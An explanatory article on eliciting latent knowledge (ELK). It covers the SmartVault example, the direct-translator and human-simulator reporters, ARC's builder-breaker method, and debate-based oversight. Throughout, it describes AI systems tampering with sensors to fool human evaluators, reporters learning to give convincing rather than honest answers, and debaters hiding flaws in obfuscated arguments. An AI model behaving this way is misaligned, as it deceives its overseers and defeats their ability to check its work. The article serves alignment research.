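# Proposed solutions to eliciting latent knowledge and their counterexamples

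## The problem, the two kinds of reporter, and what counts as a counterexample

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because the system uses it to make predictions or choose actions without putting it into words. Developers can reward answers that look right, but false answers can look right too, so a system that has learned to give convincing answers may score as well as one that has learned to give honest ones. Work on ELK consists largely of training strategies meant to produce an honest system, and of counterexamples, which describe cases where a strategy would produce one that is merely convincing.

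Paul Christiano, a researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), worked towards the problem in blog posts during 2021. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagined an AI that learns to do a task and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world. He worried that it might learn to predict what a human would answer instead of answering honestly, since both policies fit the training answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) gave the problem its name, its standard example and a method for testing solutions on paper. ARC summed up the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers still use the vocabulary, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models that uses the same two kinds of answerer.

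### The SmartVault

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that no human knows how to operate them all, so an AI does it. The AI's core is the *predictor*, a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks one whose forecast footage looks good to human evaluators, or to a model trained to predict their judgments.

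In this arrangement, the footage can look good even when the diamond is not safe. Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. *Tampering* is any event that makes the sensors show something other than what is happening. The evaluators cannot follow a complicated plan step by step, so they judge it by the footage and give the highest rating to a plan that ends in successful tampering. Scott Alexander points out in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) that a thief does not have to outwit the AI for this to happen. If taping a photograph over the lens earns a good rating, training can push the AI towards helping the thief do it.

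Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras but don't want to depend on them. Extra sensors may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and having to keep adding them to protect a diamond from your own security system is already a bad position to be in. They would rather use the information the predictor has already computed. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has replaced the video feed, then the replacement must be represented somewhere in its *latent state*, the internal variables or activations from which it computes the forecast.

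So they add a second model, the *reporter*, which reads the latent state and answers questions in human language. An evaluator asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" is enough to reject the plan, even if the evaluator doesn't understand how the theft works. The difficulty is training the reporter to answer honestly.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

To work out what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Each node represents a fact, anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes' values, and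 reads off the node for the later footage.

The human evaluators are also assumed to use a Bayes net, but with different nodes. They see the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, infer the values of the other nodes as well as they can, and answer a question using the nodes relevant to it.

The wanted reporter is the *direct translator*. It takes what the predictor has inferred and works out what values the human's nodes ought to have. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's whereabouts, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's node to match. If the robber has it, the answer is "no", whatever the camera shows. (Translation gets harder as the predictor's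 concepts drift away from human ones, a gap known as ontology mismatch.)

The unwanted reporter is the *human simulator*. It takes the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage from the predictor, then uses them to do inference in the human's net. It reports what a human who had watched that footage would believe, ignoring everything else the predictor has worked out.

Christiano put the difference in symbols in another of the 2021 posts, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *s* be a possible history of the world in the human's terms, *P* the human's probabilities over such histories, and *O*(*s*) what the cameras would record if *s* happened. Primes mark the AI's versions of the same things. For a question *q* and footage ω:

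HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

The function *c* maps a history in the AI's terms to the matching history in the human's terms, and Answer gives a reply based on a distribution over human histories. The upper line uses the human's beliefs for inference, while the lower line uses the AI's beliefs and then translates the result with *c*. Suppose someone hacks a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. *c* maps the AI's "hacked camera" to the human's "hacked camera" and the AI's "real cat" to the human's "real cat". A reporter that translates through the footage maps both to "real cat", because the footage is the same in both cases.

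### The baseline strategy

Most people would first try training the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence, hoping that it keeps answering truthfully when the questions get harder. Christiano and colleagues call this the baseline. For training data, they imagine a weak AI that runs the vault, makes plans people can fully understand, and attempts tampering so crude that people always notice it.

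The hope is reasonable because the predictor has to understand the situation to forecast it, and translating that understanding into words may be the easiest way to answer questions about it. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano described his impression from seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers. A large fraction of those optimistic about alignment, he thought, expected some strategy to make capable models generalize in this honest way.

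Here is how the two reporters do on the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| Case | Footage | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a robber clumsily tapes a photo over the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand, some tape, a flat picture of a diamond | No | No | No |
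| After training: a plan no human can follow removes the diamond and fakes the feed | Diamond on pedestal | None (a human would say yes) | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label in the training set, so both have a training loss of zero. They differ only in the last row, which the developers can't add to the training set because a human labelling it from the footage would get it wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which developers train an AI to report the weather. They see measurements of rainfall and temperature but never see whether the sun was shining, so their feedback cannot directly reflect the sunshine.

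The table shows that the data don't determine whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower its loss, would find the human simulator. Nothing else in the baseline determines it either.

Labelling errors break the tie between the two reporters in favour of the human simulator. Suppose a training set of 10,000 cases includes one well-hidden theft, and the labeller, fooled by the footage, marks the diamond as safe. The direct translator loses a point for correctly answering that it isn't, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and keeps its perfect score. Christiano and colleagues nonetheless assume flawless labels, since the reporters tie even then. They see several promising ways to reduce errors: penalise an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is better, train an AI critic to point out how the human might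 be mistaken, and recheck or discard the few labels with the most influence on the reporter. They also expect that any strategy that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would tolerate some small rate of error.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test strategies by playing a game between two roles, which one person can play alone. The baseline has already been through one round of it:

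1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train on questions that humans can answer with confidence.)
2. The breaker proposes a test case, saying how the predictor works and how the humans answer questions. (Both use Bayes nets, and the nets differ.)
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should find in that case. (The direct translator.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could find instead. (The human simulator.)
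5. The builder may attack the scenario, by demanding more detail, looking for an inconsistency in it, or arguing that the strategy would find the good reporter after all.

Whoever loses the argument has to find something new, either another test case for the breaker or another strategy for the builder. ARC hoped to end up with either a strategy nobody could break or a test case that defeated every strategy anyone could think of.

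The players mostly describe their strategies and counterexamples in prose. These can be vague for the same reason that mathematicians accept informal proofs: either player can be asked to fill in the details, and an idea fails if it doesn't hold up when its proposer tries. The breaker also can't use every reporter that fits the training data. For example, a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", fits training data from other years, but Christiano and colleagues don't count it against a strategy that only improves the data. They expect ordinary *regularizers*, penalties added to the training loss to favour one well-fitting reporter over another, to rule out anything so contrived, whereas the human simulator is much more natural to learn.

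To win, the breaker must show that the trained model gives a bad answer despite knowing better, which takes three separate claims.

The model has to understand the question. It understands well enough if it can predict what humans would say about almost any hypothetical case involving "diamond" and "in the room", because it then has enough information to determine what the words mean.

In a counterexample, the reporter's answer has to be unambiguously wrong. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, it is clearly wrong to say the diamond is still there. The right answer is unclear if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with fresh carbon over many years, so the breaker can't use that case as a counterexample. Restricting the problem to clear answers about familiar things is called narrow elicitation.

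The model must also know that the answer is wrong. The usual evidence is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place. For example, it might predict footage of a diamond because it expects a convincing fake, yet deny that the diamond was replaced. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge. They list signs of it, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and lowers the model's loss by doing so. A human ultimately judges whether the case is clear. The counterexamples to the baseline and its successors don't depend on borderline knowledge, where relying on human judgment would be a serious weakness. The human simulator would deny even the simplest theft as long as the footage looked fine.

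### Competitiveness and the worst case

A builder could make the game much easier by using unlimited resources, so Christiano and colleagues also require a solution to be *competitive*. They compare it with the "unaligned benchmark", which is the same predictor trained with no attempt to make it answer questions. The question-answering model must perform the original task about as well, run in about the same time, and need only a little more computation to train. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation needed to train the benchmark. They require this because if honest answers are very expensive, somebody will have an incentive to build a cheaper system without them.

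Under the last rule, *worst-case analysis*, one plausible failing case rules out a strategy, even if that case is unlikely. Christiano describes the same standard in *My research methodology*. He looks for competitive training algorithms where nobody can tell a plausible story in which the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He grants that this is a much higher bar than working in practice.

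ARC's main argument for the rule is that researchers might get little warning before a strategy fails and have little time to replace it, particularly if progress is fast. A strategy that works on AI of roughly human ability may depend on people being able to catch the AI out, and it could stop working soon after they no longer can. A second, practical argument is that a researcher can try out many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and can consider models more capable than any that exist. Not everyone agrees that this is the right standard.

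The rule also explains why a test case as artificial as the Bayes net matters. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real predictor would be much messier, full of shortcuts and special-purpose heuristics. But inference in a Bayes net is a possible way to reason about at least some of the world, and they expect real models to do something like it some of the time. They also see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier to train. They think it would be strange if a strategy worked on a complicated predictor but failed on this simple one, where it is easy to specify what the honest reporter should do.

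## When honest translation is expensive or undefined

The direct translator and the human simulator can do equally well on the training data, so which one training finds must depend on something other than accuracy. It could plausibly depend on how many parameters a reporter needs or how much computation it uses per answer. The direct translator at first seems to need less of both, because it only has to locate the relevant information in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world and do inference in it to answer any question.

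Christiano and colleagues point out that this comparison can reverse. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, so the work it requires depends on the human's model and stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator has to bridge the gap between the predictor's concepts and the human's, and that gap has no obvious limit. For example, to report how many people are in a room, the translator has to recognise which bodies are people if the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies. If the predictor represents it as molecules, the translator first has to assemble them into bodies, and there could be further layers of atoms and fields below that. Each layer adds to the translator's work. The physical world has finite complexity, so the layers can't continue forever, but there only need to be enough of them for the human simulator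 to require less work.

Christiano had made a more abstract version of the argument in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Both reporters rely on the AI's model of the world and some way of putting answers into language. The human simulator also needs the human's model, while the direct translator needs the map *c* from the AI's histories to the human's. Christiano bet that *c* takes more bits to specify. He reasoned that people arrive at their model of the world by something like a search for simple models that predict well, so a training procedure that favours simple functions should find that model easily. He saw no comparable reason for *c* to be simple. He also called the argument shaky. If the whole system has to model humans anyway, then *c* and the AI's model together already determine most of the human's model, so specifying *c* might reduce the bits needed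 elsewhere. He suggested checking the argument against specific examples.

### Three ways for the concepts to differ

ARC usually illustrates ontology mismatch with physics. People think in terms of solid objects, fluids and some complicated stuff they don't quite understand, while the AI models the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for building examples but unlikely in practice. If it did happen, they expect ordinary science would be unusually good at working out how the new structures make up the old ones.

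The AI could also use higher-level concepts than ours. For example, it might make long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology without ever representing what any individual believes or wants. It could still predict what individuals would say, so a reporter trained on questions about individuals might learn only to predict their statements.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats a "messy" mismatch as the most worrying kind, where the AI's thinking doesn't divide into anything a person would recognise as abstractions. Rules of thumb about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or the AI might reason directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. The report's example is large language models, in which researchers in 2021 could recognise some structures but could not make out a great deal of the rest.

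ARC uses the term *ontology identification* for the part of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that somehow corresponds to the human's, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. ARC credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with taking up the problem long before it did. ARC was very unsure how much of ELK this part covers, and wrote that it might be 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

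### Gliders and cell counts

Christiano and colleagues make the scaling argument precise using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a toy world consisting of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The predictor has learned these rules, and its latent state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. It discards every history that conflicts with the observations so far, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses the result to predict later observations.

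The humans in this world never see individual cells, because their sensors report only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these counts they have inferred a handful of objects, much as we infer an apple from a red, shiny blob. A D has size 5 and moves diagonally, an E has size 13 and moves horizontally or vertically, and a C alternates between sizes 6 and 8. They label confusing regions "active" or "stable", and they have rough laws, such as that an active region emits a D on 2% of steps. They don't know that a D is a particular pattern of five cells, which players of the Game of Life call a glider.

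Every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator answers like this:

1. Look up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object.
2. Check each history in the predictor's distribution for that pattern at that place and time.
3. Add up the probabilities of the histories that contain it.

The human simulator works differently:

1. For each history, compute the counts that the sensors would report.
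2. Infer from those counts, as a human would, which objects were where.
3. Take the probability that a human would give to the object being there, and average it over the histories, weighting each by the predictor's probability for it.

Suppose the predictor assigns 90% probability to histories in which some debris changes the counts exactly as a passing D would, and 10% to histories with a real D. The direct translator then puts the probability of a D at 10%, while the human simulator puts it at 95% if a human who saw those counts would be 95% sure of a D.

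The remaining steps add little, so the comparison depends on what each reporter has to store. The direct translator has to store whether each cell of each pattern is alive or dead, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much storage. The human simulator has to store the human's laws about objects, and a law such as "It drifts diagonally" is just as short for an object of five million cells as for one of five. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the human simulator's storage grows more slowly than the number of cells, and they give no figures.

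The table below uses made-up sizes to show how the order flips. A pattern takes one bit per cell. The human's laws take 1,000 bits per kind of object, plus ten numbers (size, speed and so on) of log₂ *n* bits each, where *n* is the number of cells in the object.

| Cells in the object | Direct translator: bits for the pattern | Human simulator: bits for the laws | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
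| 5 | 5 | 1,023 | Direct translator |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Direct translator |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,133 | Human simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,199 | Human simulator |

With these sizes, the order reverses at about 1,100 cells. Other sizes would move the crossing point but not remove it, because linear growth in *n* eventually overtakes logarithmic growth. A large pattern with a lot of repetition would need less than one bit per cell, which helps the direct translator, but the breaker can choose a world where the patterns are irregular.

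Running time behaves similarly. The direct translator compares every cell of the pattern with the grid, so an object with a thousand times as many cells takes a thousand times as long to check. Christiano and colleagues assume that the humans' sensors get coarser as their objects get bigger, which keeps human inference from slowing down nearly as much. If humans kept watching the same small blocks instead, they would have far more counts to explain. If the assumption holds, the obvious regularizers, penalties on complexity and on computation time, can both favor the human simulator.

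Three short rules and a distribution over starting grids are enough to create this problem, even with a simple predictor. A messier predictor might delay the problem until the predictor is larger. As a deliberate caricature, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works on a clean Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters and keeps working up to 10¹² parameters in a realistic network, where most of the parameters don't describe any single model of the world.

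A predictor trained on the real world already has to model people. This probably makes the problem worse, since the human simulator can reuse the predictor's model of human reasoning instead of storing its own. Christiano and colleagues leave this reuse out of their main counterexample because preventing it wouldn't be enough. A reporter could still learn to simulate humans from scratch, and that could still be simpler than translating.

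### When nobody can say what the translation is

In the Game of Life, we can at least write down what the human's objects are made of. Steinhart, in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, uses set theory to construct the glider out of cells, and argues that the method extends to other patterns and to more realistic physical systems. Nobody has a comparable account for an arbitrary predictor. Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't specify in general what the translating functions should do, or even say why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's both make good predictions because each corresponds to reality, so an honest translation would go from the predictor's nodes to reality and from there to the human's nodes. But a training procedure has no direct access to reality. It does have the footage, which the human simulator uses to get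 from the predictor's nodes to the human's. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano had also considered translating through an unobserved real world, but couldn't turn the idea into an algorithm.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later changed its mind about what the translation should be, even for simple objects. In its *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), scientists watch only two cells, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of steps. If the cells were independent, A would be alive and B would be alive 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%. They guess that something travels from A to B, and call it a glider. "Glider" then means whatever usually produces the correlation, and the aim is to find that reason inside the predictor without first describing a pattern of cells.

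Under the same approach, an atom-by-atom replica of a strawberry doesn't count as a strawberry. A strawberry's colour, seeds and flavour normally go together because it grew from another strawberry's seed, or at least because it was already a strawberry when the model's history began. In the replica, they go together because of the copying machine. The post's author first took this result for a bug and later decided it was exactly right. A reporter that looks up patterns of atoms would accept the replica, so ARC's two accounts of honest translation disagree about it. The breaker doesn't use borderline cases like this one, but a builder who wants to train the direct translator needs to know which account to aim for.

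Translation also loses whatever the human has no concept for. If the AI tracks bacteria and the human only has the concept "sick", then *c* discards the bacteria. If the AI's plan involves tiny machines that could overpower people, *c* may discard those too and leave a picture in which humans are in charge. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but by the 2021 post he tentatively thought it was manageable. He reasoned that events people can't understand only matter if they lead to consequences people can understand, and a reporter could answer questions about those consequences.

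The predictor may not represent even a familiar fact in a fixed place. If a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, a researcher can look through the neurons until they find it. But the predictor might represent the same fact as a relation, so that the diamond is in the room exactly when node 38 and node 187 have the same value. A researcher couldn't tell whether the diamond is there from either node alone. In the Game of Life, a moving D occupies different cells from one step to the next, so no fixed group of cells represents it. In the worst cases that Christiano and colleagues consider, the procedure for finding a concept is more complex than the whole predictor. Interpretability, the study of networks through their internal workings, then has the same difficulty as training a reporter. There are so many ways to read the network that a researcher can make up the structure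 they hoped to find.

The predictor may also never have worked the fact out. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes plans that contain all the information needed to locate the diamond and leave no ambiguity about its position, but for which some reasonable kinds of predictor would lead the direct translator to answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. Training that scores a predictor only on footage doesn't reward it for computing anything that never affects the footage. Under ARC's rules, a case counts against a training strategy only if the model knows that its answer is wrong, so these cases don't count, but the diamond's owner could still be told "yes" when the diamond was gone.

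### Models inside the predictor

So far the predictor has been one fixed model, but a powerful predictor might build other models while it runs. For example, it might work out which objects are in the vault, then train a specialized model to simulate how they interact. Christiano and colleagues call the general case *learned optimization*. The inner model has its own latent knowledge, and the outer reporter can't learn that model's structure in advance because the model may be different for every input. The outer reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem, and train an inner reporter, each time it answered a question.

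Developers who know about ELK can choose a careful method over plain gradient descent, but they have no obvious way to make the outer reporter do the same. The outer reporter could learn to use plain gradient descent to train its inner reporters to answer as a human would. Christiano and colleagues call such an outer reporter the meta-human-simulator, and it scores perfectly on the training questions.

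*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expects that a predictor's logical deductions need no special treatment, because a direct translator should be able to handle the conclusions much like inferences in a Bayes net. Translation is harder when the predictor trains or consults an opaque model. For example, the predictor might use an inner model to decide which calculations to do on something like pen and paper. Knowledge could then build up in both the inner model and the calculations, turning one ELK problem into two smaller ones. A real system might contain many such models with no clear boundaries between them.

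One of their ideas is to make the reporter supply a certificate along with its answer, meaning evidence that the answer is a good one. If the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well gives a certain answer, for instance, that is some evidence for the answer, and an inner search for such a function could pass the evidence outwards. They also consider changing nothing, in the hope that whatever pushes the outer reporter towards honesty does the same for the inner one, but don't find this especially plausible for any regularizer they discuss. An inner reasoner might recognise that an input could never have appeared in training, and start behaving differently. (Their remaining idea, imitative generalization, tries to learn the inner model in a form that people can use.)

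They set learned optimizers aside because any solution to that problem would probably build on a solution to ontology identification. They think their best available methods might plausibly cope with ontology mismatch if they had to use them on a powerful AI at short notice. They expect the same methods would almost certainly fail on large enough models with learned optimizers.

### The hope that good models share our concepts

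An optimist can reply that capable predictors won't represent the world in such alien ways. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful, so a wide range of systems that learn to predict it will end up with roughly the same ones. Most of the detail in an object makes no difference at a distance. You can predict how a diamond will look from across the room, or whether it will still be there tomorrow, from a short summary that leaves out the position of every atom. A predictor with limited computation would benefit from the same summary. If it uses one, the translation of "diamond" stays short as the predictor grows, and a predictor that tracks every cell is a poor guide to what capable AI will be like.

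Wentworth's *pointers problem* is the question of "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the environment, or in another model of the world, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. Christiano and colleagues regard it as essentially equivalent to ontology identification. The natural abstraction hypothesis would give a reason to expect that such functions exist and are simple, but someone would still have to find them.

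Christiano and colleagues accept that AI systems may mostly think in human concepts, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident of it, and they think models might become harder to understand as they pass human ability. Their alien sociologist example also counts against the hypothesis, because the summary that best predicts the observations needn't be the one people care about. Under worst-case analysis, the builder would have to argue that gradient descent always finds human concepts, not just usually, or propose a training method that makes it do so. A much weaker claim is enough for someone who only wants a method that works on the systems people actually build.

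Even if the hypothesis were true, training might still produce a human simulator. "What a person watching this would believe" is also a natural concept, and a predictor that has to forecast what people do will probably have it. Christiano and colleagues mention the risk that a researcher looking for a diamond neuron will find one that means "a human thinks there is a diamond", though its connections to other neurons might reveal the difference. Shared concepts would weaken the scaling argument by keeping honest translation easy to compute, but the human simulator might be easy to compute too, and both would still fit the training data. An experiment to distinguish them would need cases where the footage is misleading but the experimenters know the truth. They could then check whether the predictor's "diamond" variable follows the truth or what a viewer would believe.

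## Better training data and better-informed labellers

If the training set included enough cases where the footage misleads but somebody knows the truth, gradient descent would tend to favour the direct translator, which would get those cases right, over the human simulator, which would get them wrong. The baseline's labellers can't supply such cases, so Christiano and colleagues look for labellers who know more. They try a person who did the tampering, then a person with AI assistants, and each time they find a dishonest reporter that would still match every label.

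### A labeller who did the tampering

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault's actuators by hand, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the result. Because the operator chose the actions to hack the camera, they know the footage is false even when it looks normal.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with software vulnerabilities. In their example, the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever observer, who sees the footage and the actions, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90. The plan uses none of those, so the observer concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If the observer's three ideas were a random draw from the hundred, they would include number 9 only 3% of the time. A reporter that simulates this observer would therefore mislabel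 nearly all of the operator's attacks. The direct translator would label them correctly whenever the predictor had inferred what the operator did.

The breaker responds with a better human simulator. The observer missed the operator's idea but would have understood it if the operator had explained it. The new reporter therefore simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for signs of all hundred vulnerabilities in turn. It finds that the actions exploit number 9 and reports tampering. This reporter does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net, while the original human simulator did inference there only about as well as a person does.

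Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to keep up with the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage after an attack on vulnerability 9, it presumably had to recognise the vulnerability, and a reporter doing its best in the human's net should recognise it too. If the predictor misses the attack, the direct translator will miss it as well. Either way, no training case favours the direct translator. (This assumes that inference in the human's net is easy enough for the reporter to keep up, which a builder might dispute.)

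The operator could try to hide something that no observer could find, for example by writing a message and encrypting it. An identical observer would need exponentially long to decrypt the message, but the predictor probably couldn't decrypt it either. The direct translator would then have nothing to report, so the case wouldn't distinguish the two reporters.

The thorough human simulator fails once the vault's AI knows things that people don't. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack in which the AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The human's net doesn't represent this fact, so even perfect inference in it wouldn't reveal the attack. The direct translator's answer would reveal it, but the thorough human simulator's answer would be that the diamond is safe.

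A builder might object that the labels came from operators who always knew what they had done, so the reporter would presumably simulate an operator who had designed the transistor attack. Christiano and colleagues reply that a human operator who carried out those actions would probably have found them by chance, and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching. They concede that this isn't the most likely explanation for such a sequence of actions, but think a model might plausibly generalize this way because it would never have seen anything so improbable in training. The most likely explanation might be something worse, such as that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions.

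### AI assistants that extend human knowledge

If the labellers are missing a concept, perhaps somebody can teach it to them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to understand the world better, from reading a book to running an experiment. People working alone might not keep up with a fast-learning AI, so the proposal has AI assistants do much of the science and explain their findings. An operator who had learned the fact about transistors could then carry out the attack and label it correctly. The thorough human simulator would get that case wrong, because it only does inference in the net people had before the lesson.

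The assistants might themselves mislead people. Researchers have proposed several ways to train them safely:

- In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and the training rewards whichever one the judge believes. The debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge only has to check one small claim.
- In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and handing those to copies of the current AI. Developers train the next AI to reproduce what the person and the copies achieved together, and then repeat the process.
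- In *recursive reward modelling*, people rate an AI's work with the help of AI systems that they have already trained to assist with such ratings, and the ratings become the reward for the new AI.

All of these methods split tasks into pieces until a human can evaluate the smallest pieces directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the methods work, meaning that the assistants do science as well as they can and honestly describe the results. Christiano had spent some time studying obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe difficulties would arise even under this generous assumption.

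The difficulty here is the amount of computation required. Gradient descent builds the predictor's knowledge by changing parameters in whatever way improves the forecasts, while science improves a person's knowledge through changes that the person understands. At first sight, there is no reason why both should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. They find it very plausible that a more powerful future version would take significantly more computation to train if it also had to break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In that case, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

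This becomes a counterexample because a solution has to be competitive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and developers will use another 10 to make it honest. An assistant that could teach people everything the predictor knows would need 1,000. With 10 units, the assistants can teach people only some of it. The labels then depend on the best understanding people can reach with those 10 units, and a reporter that does its best inference using that understanding matches all the labels. It misses any tampering that relies on the rest of what the predictor knows.

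### Whether science has to cost more

Christiano and colleagues don't measure either quantity. They use the protein example to make the difference plausible, but it requires more of the assistants than the diamond's owner would. The owner doesn't need to know why a protein folds, or how a transistor works, to learn that the camera is showing a false picture. An assistant might say "this pattern of voltages corrupts the camera's memory, so try it on a spare camera", which could take much less work than teaching the physics behind it. The counterexample works only if the knowledge that is hard to teach allows tampering that people can't detect, and the assistants have no easy way to warn them. That might be rare in practice, but under worst-case analysis the breaker needs only one plausible case, and a predictor full of facts that nobody has explained provides many possible cases.

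Christiano and colleagues say the builder could defeat the counterexample by arguing convincingly that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how to make that argument or how to catch the breaker in a contradiction. The breaker could keep answering "no" each time the builder suggested a procedure by which people might discover the fact about transistors.

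Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after a 2022 contest for new strategies, leaves the builder with a similar possible response. By then, ARC used "human simulator" to mean a model that simulates the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps humans train another, and so on. Such a model might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or it might answer every question correctly. ARC thought that showing either would require a new argument. A builder who relied on complexity would also have to make sure that the complexity mattered for predicting the training data.

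Removing the limit on cost wouldn't settle the question either. Somebody would still have to show that people with assistants eventually learn every relevant thing the predictor knows, and a proof of that would come close to solving ELK itself. (*Imitative generalization* takes another route, in which people adopt what gradient descent finds instead of rediscovering it.)

Despite the counterexample, Christiano and colleagues would use AI assistants if they had to make a powerful AI safe at short notice. They would push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as possible. They thought this might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, especially alongside deliberately tricky inputs. They would also collect labels from different people, who might make different mistakes, and keep some of the data from the predictor so that it couldn't reliably predict what the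 evaluators could notice.

### Knowledge that debaters cannot break into steps

ARC assumed that debate produces honest assistants. Researchers who work on debate can't assume this, and their results are evidence about how much of a predictor's knowledge debate could bring out. Their main obstacle has been the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can tell which is false. The honest opponent may know there is a flaw but lose because they can't find it. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that this had happened in experiments without anyone planning it.

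An earlier version of debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge, which gives up most of the savings. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the savings by giving the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument for that answer into subclaims.
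2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can give low probabilities to the subclaims it doubts. If the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is wrong, the argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs comparable computation and whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth.

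The drawback is that an honest prover can lose if small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims in its argument can cause a large error in the conclusion. The guarantee that it wins therefore covers only *stable* arguments. A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability because the earlier one had led to an error in the main theorem. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the subclaims can shift the conclusion by at most ρε.

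For example, suppose a conclusion follows only if all of 100 subclaims are true, and they are. The estimator can assign a 1% probability to each of 100 scenarios, with a different subclaim failing in each. It then gives each subclaim only a 1% chance of being false but gives the conclusion a 100% chance of failing, so ρ is 100. Now suppose the conclusion needs only a majority of 101 true subclaims. At least 51 would have to fail together, so a 1% chance of each being false can shift the conclusion's probability by only about 2%, and ρ is about 2.

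Unstable arguments also make training harder. An honest prover can expect a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate of depth *d*. At depth 2, that is 1/8 when ρ is 2 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 100. The guarantee of correct answers holds only if the players' trained strategies earn almost as much as their best strategies would, with a shortfall that is a small fraction of the honest prover's expected reward.

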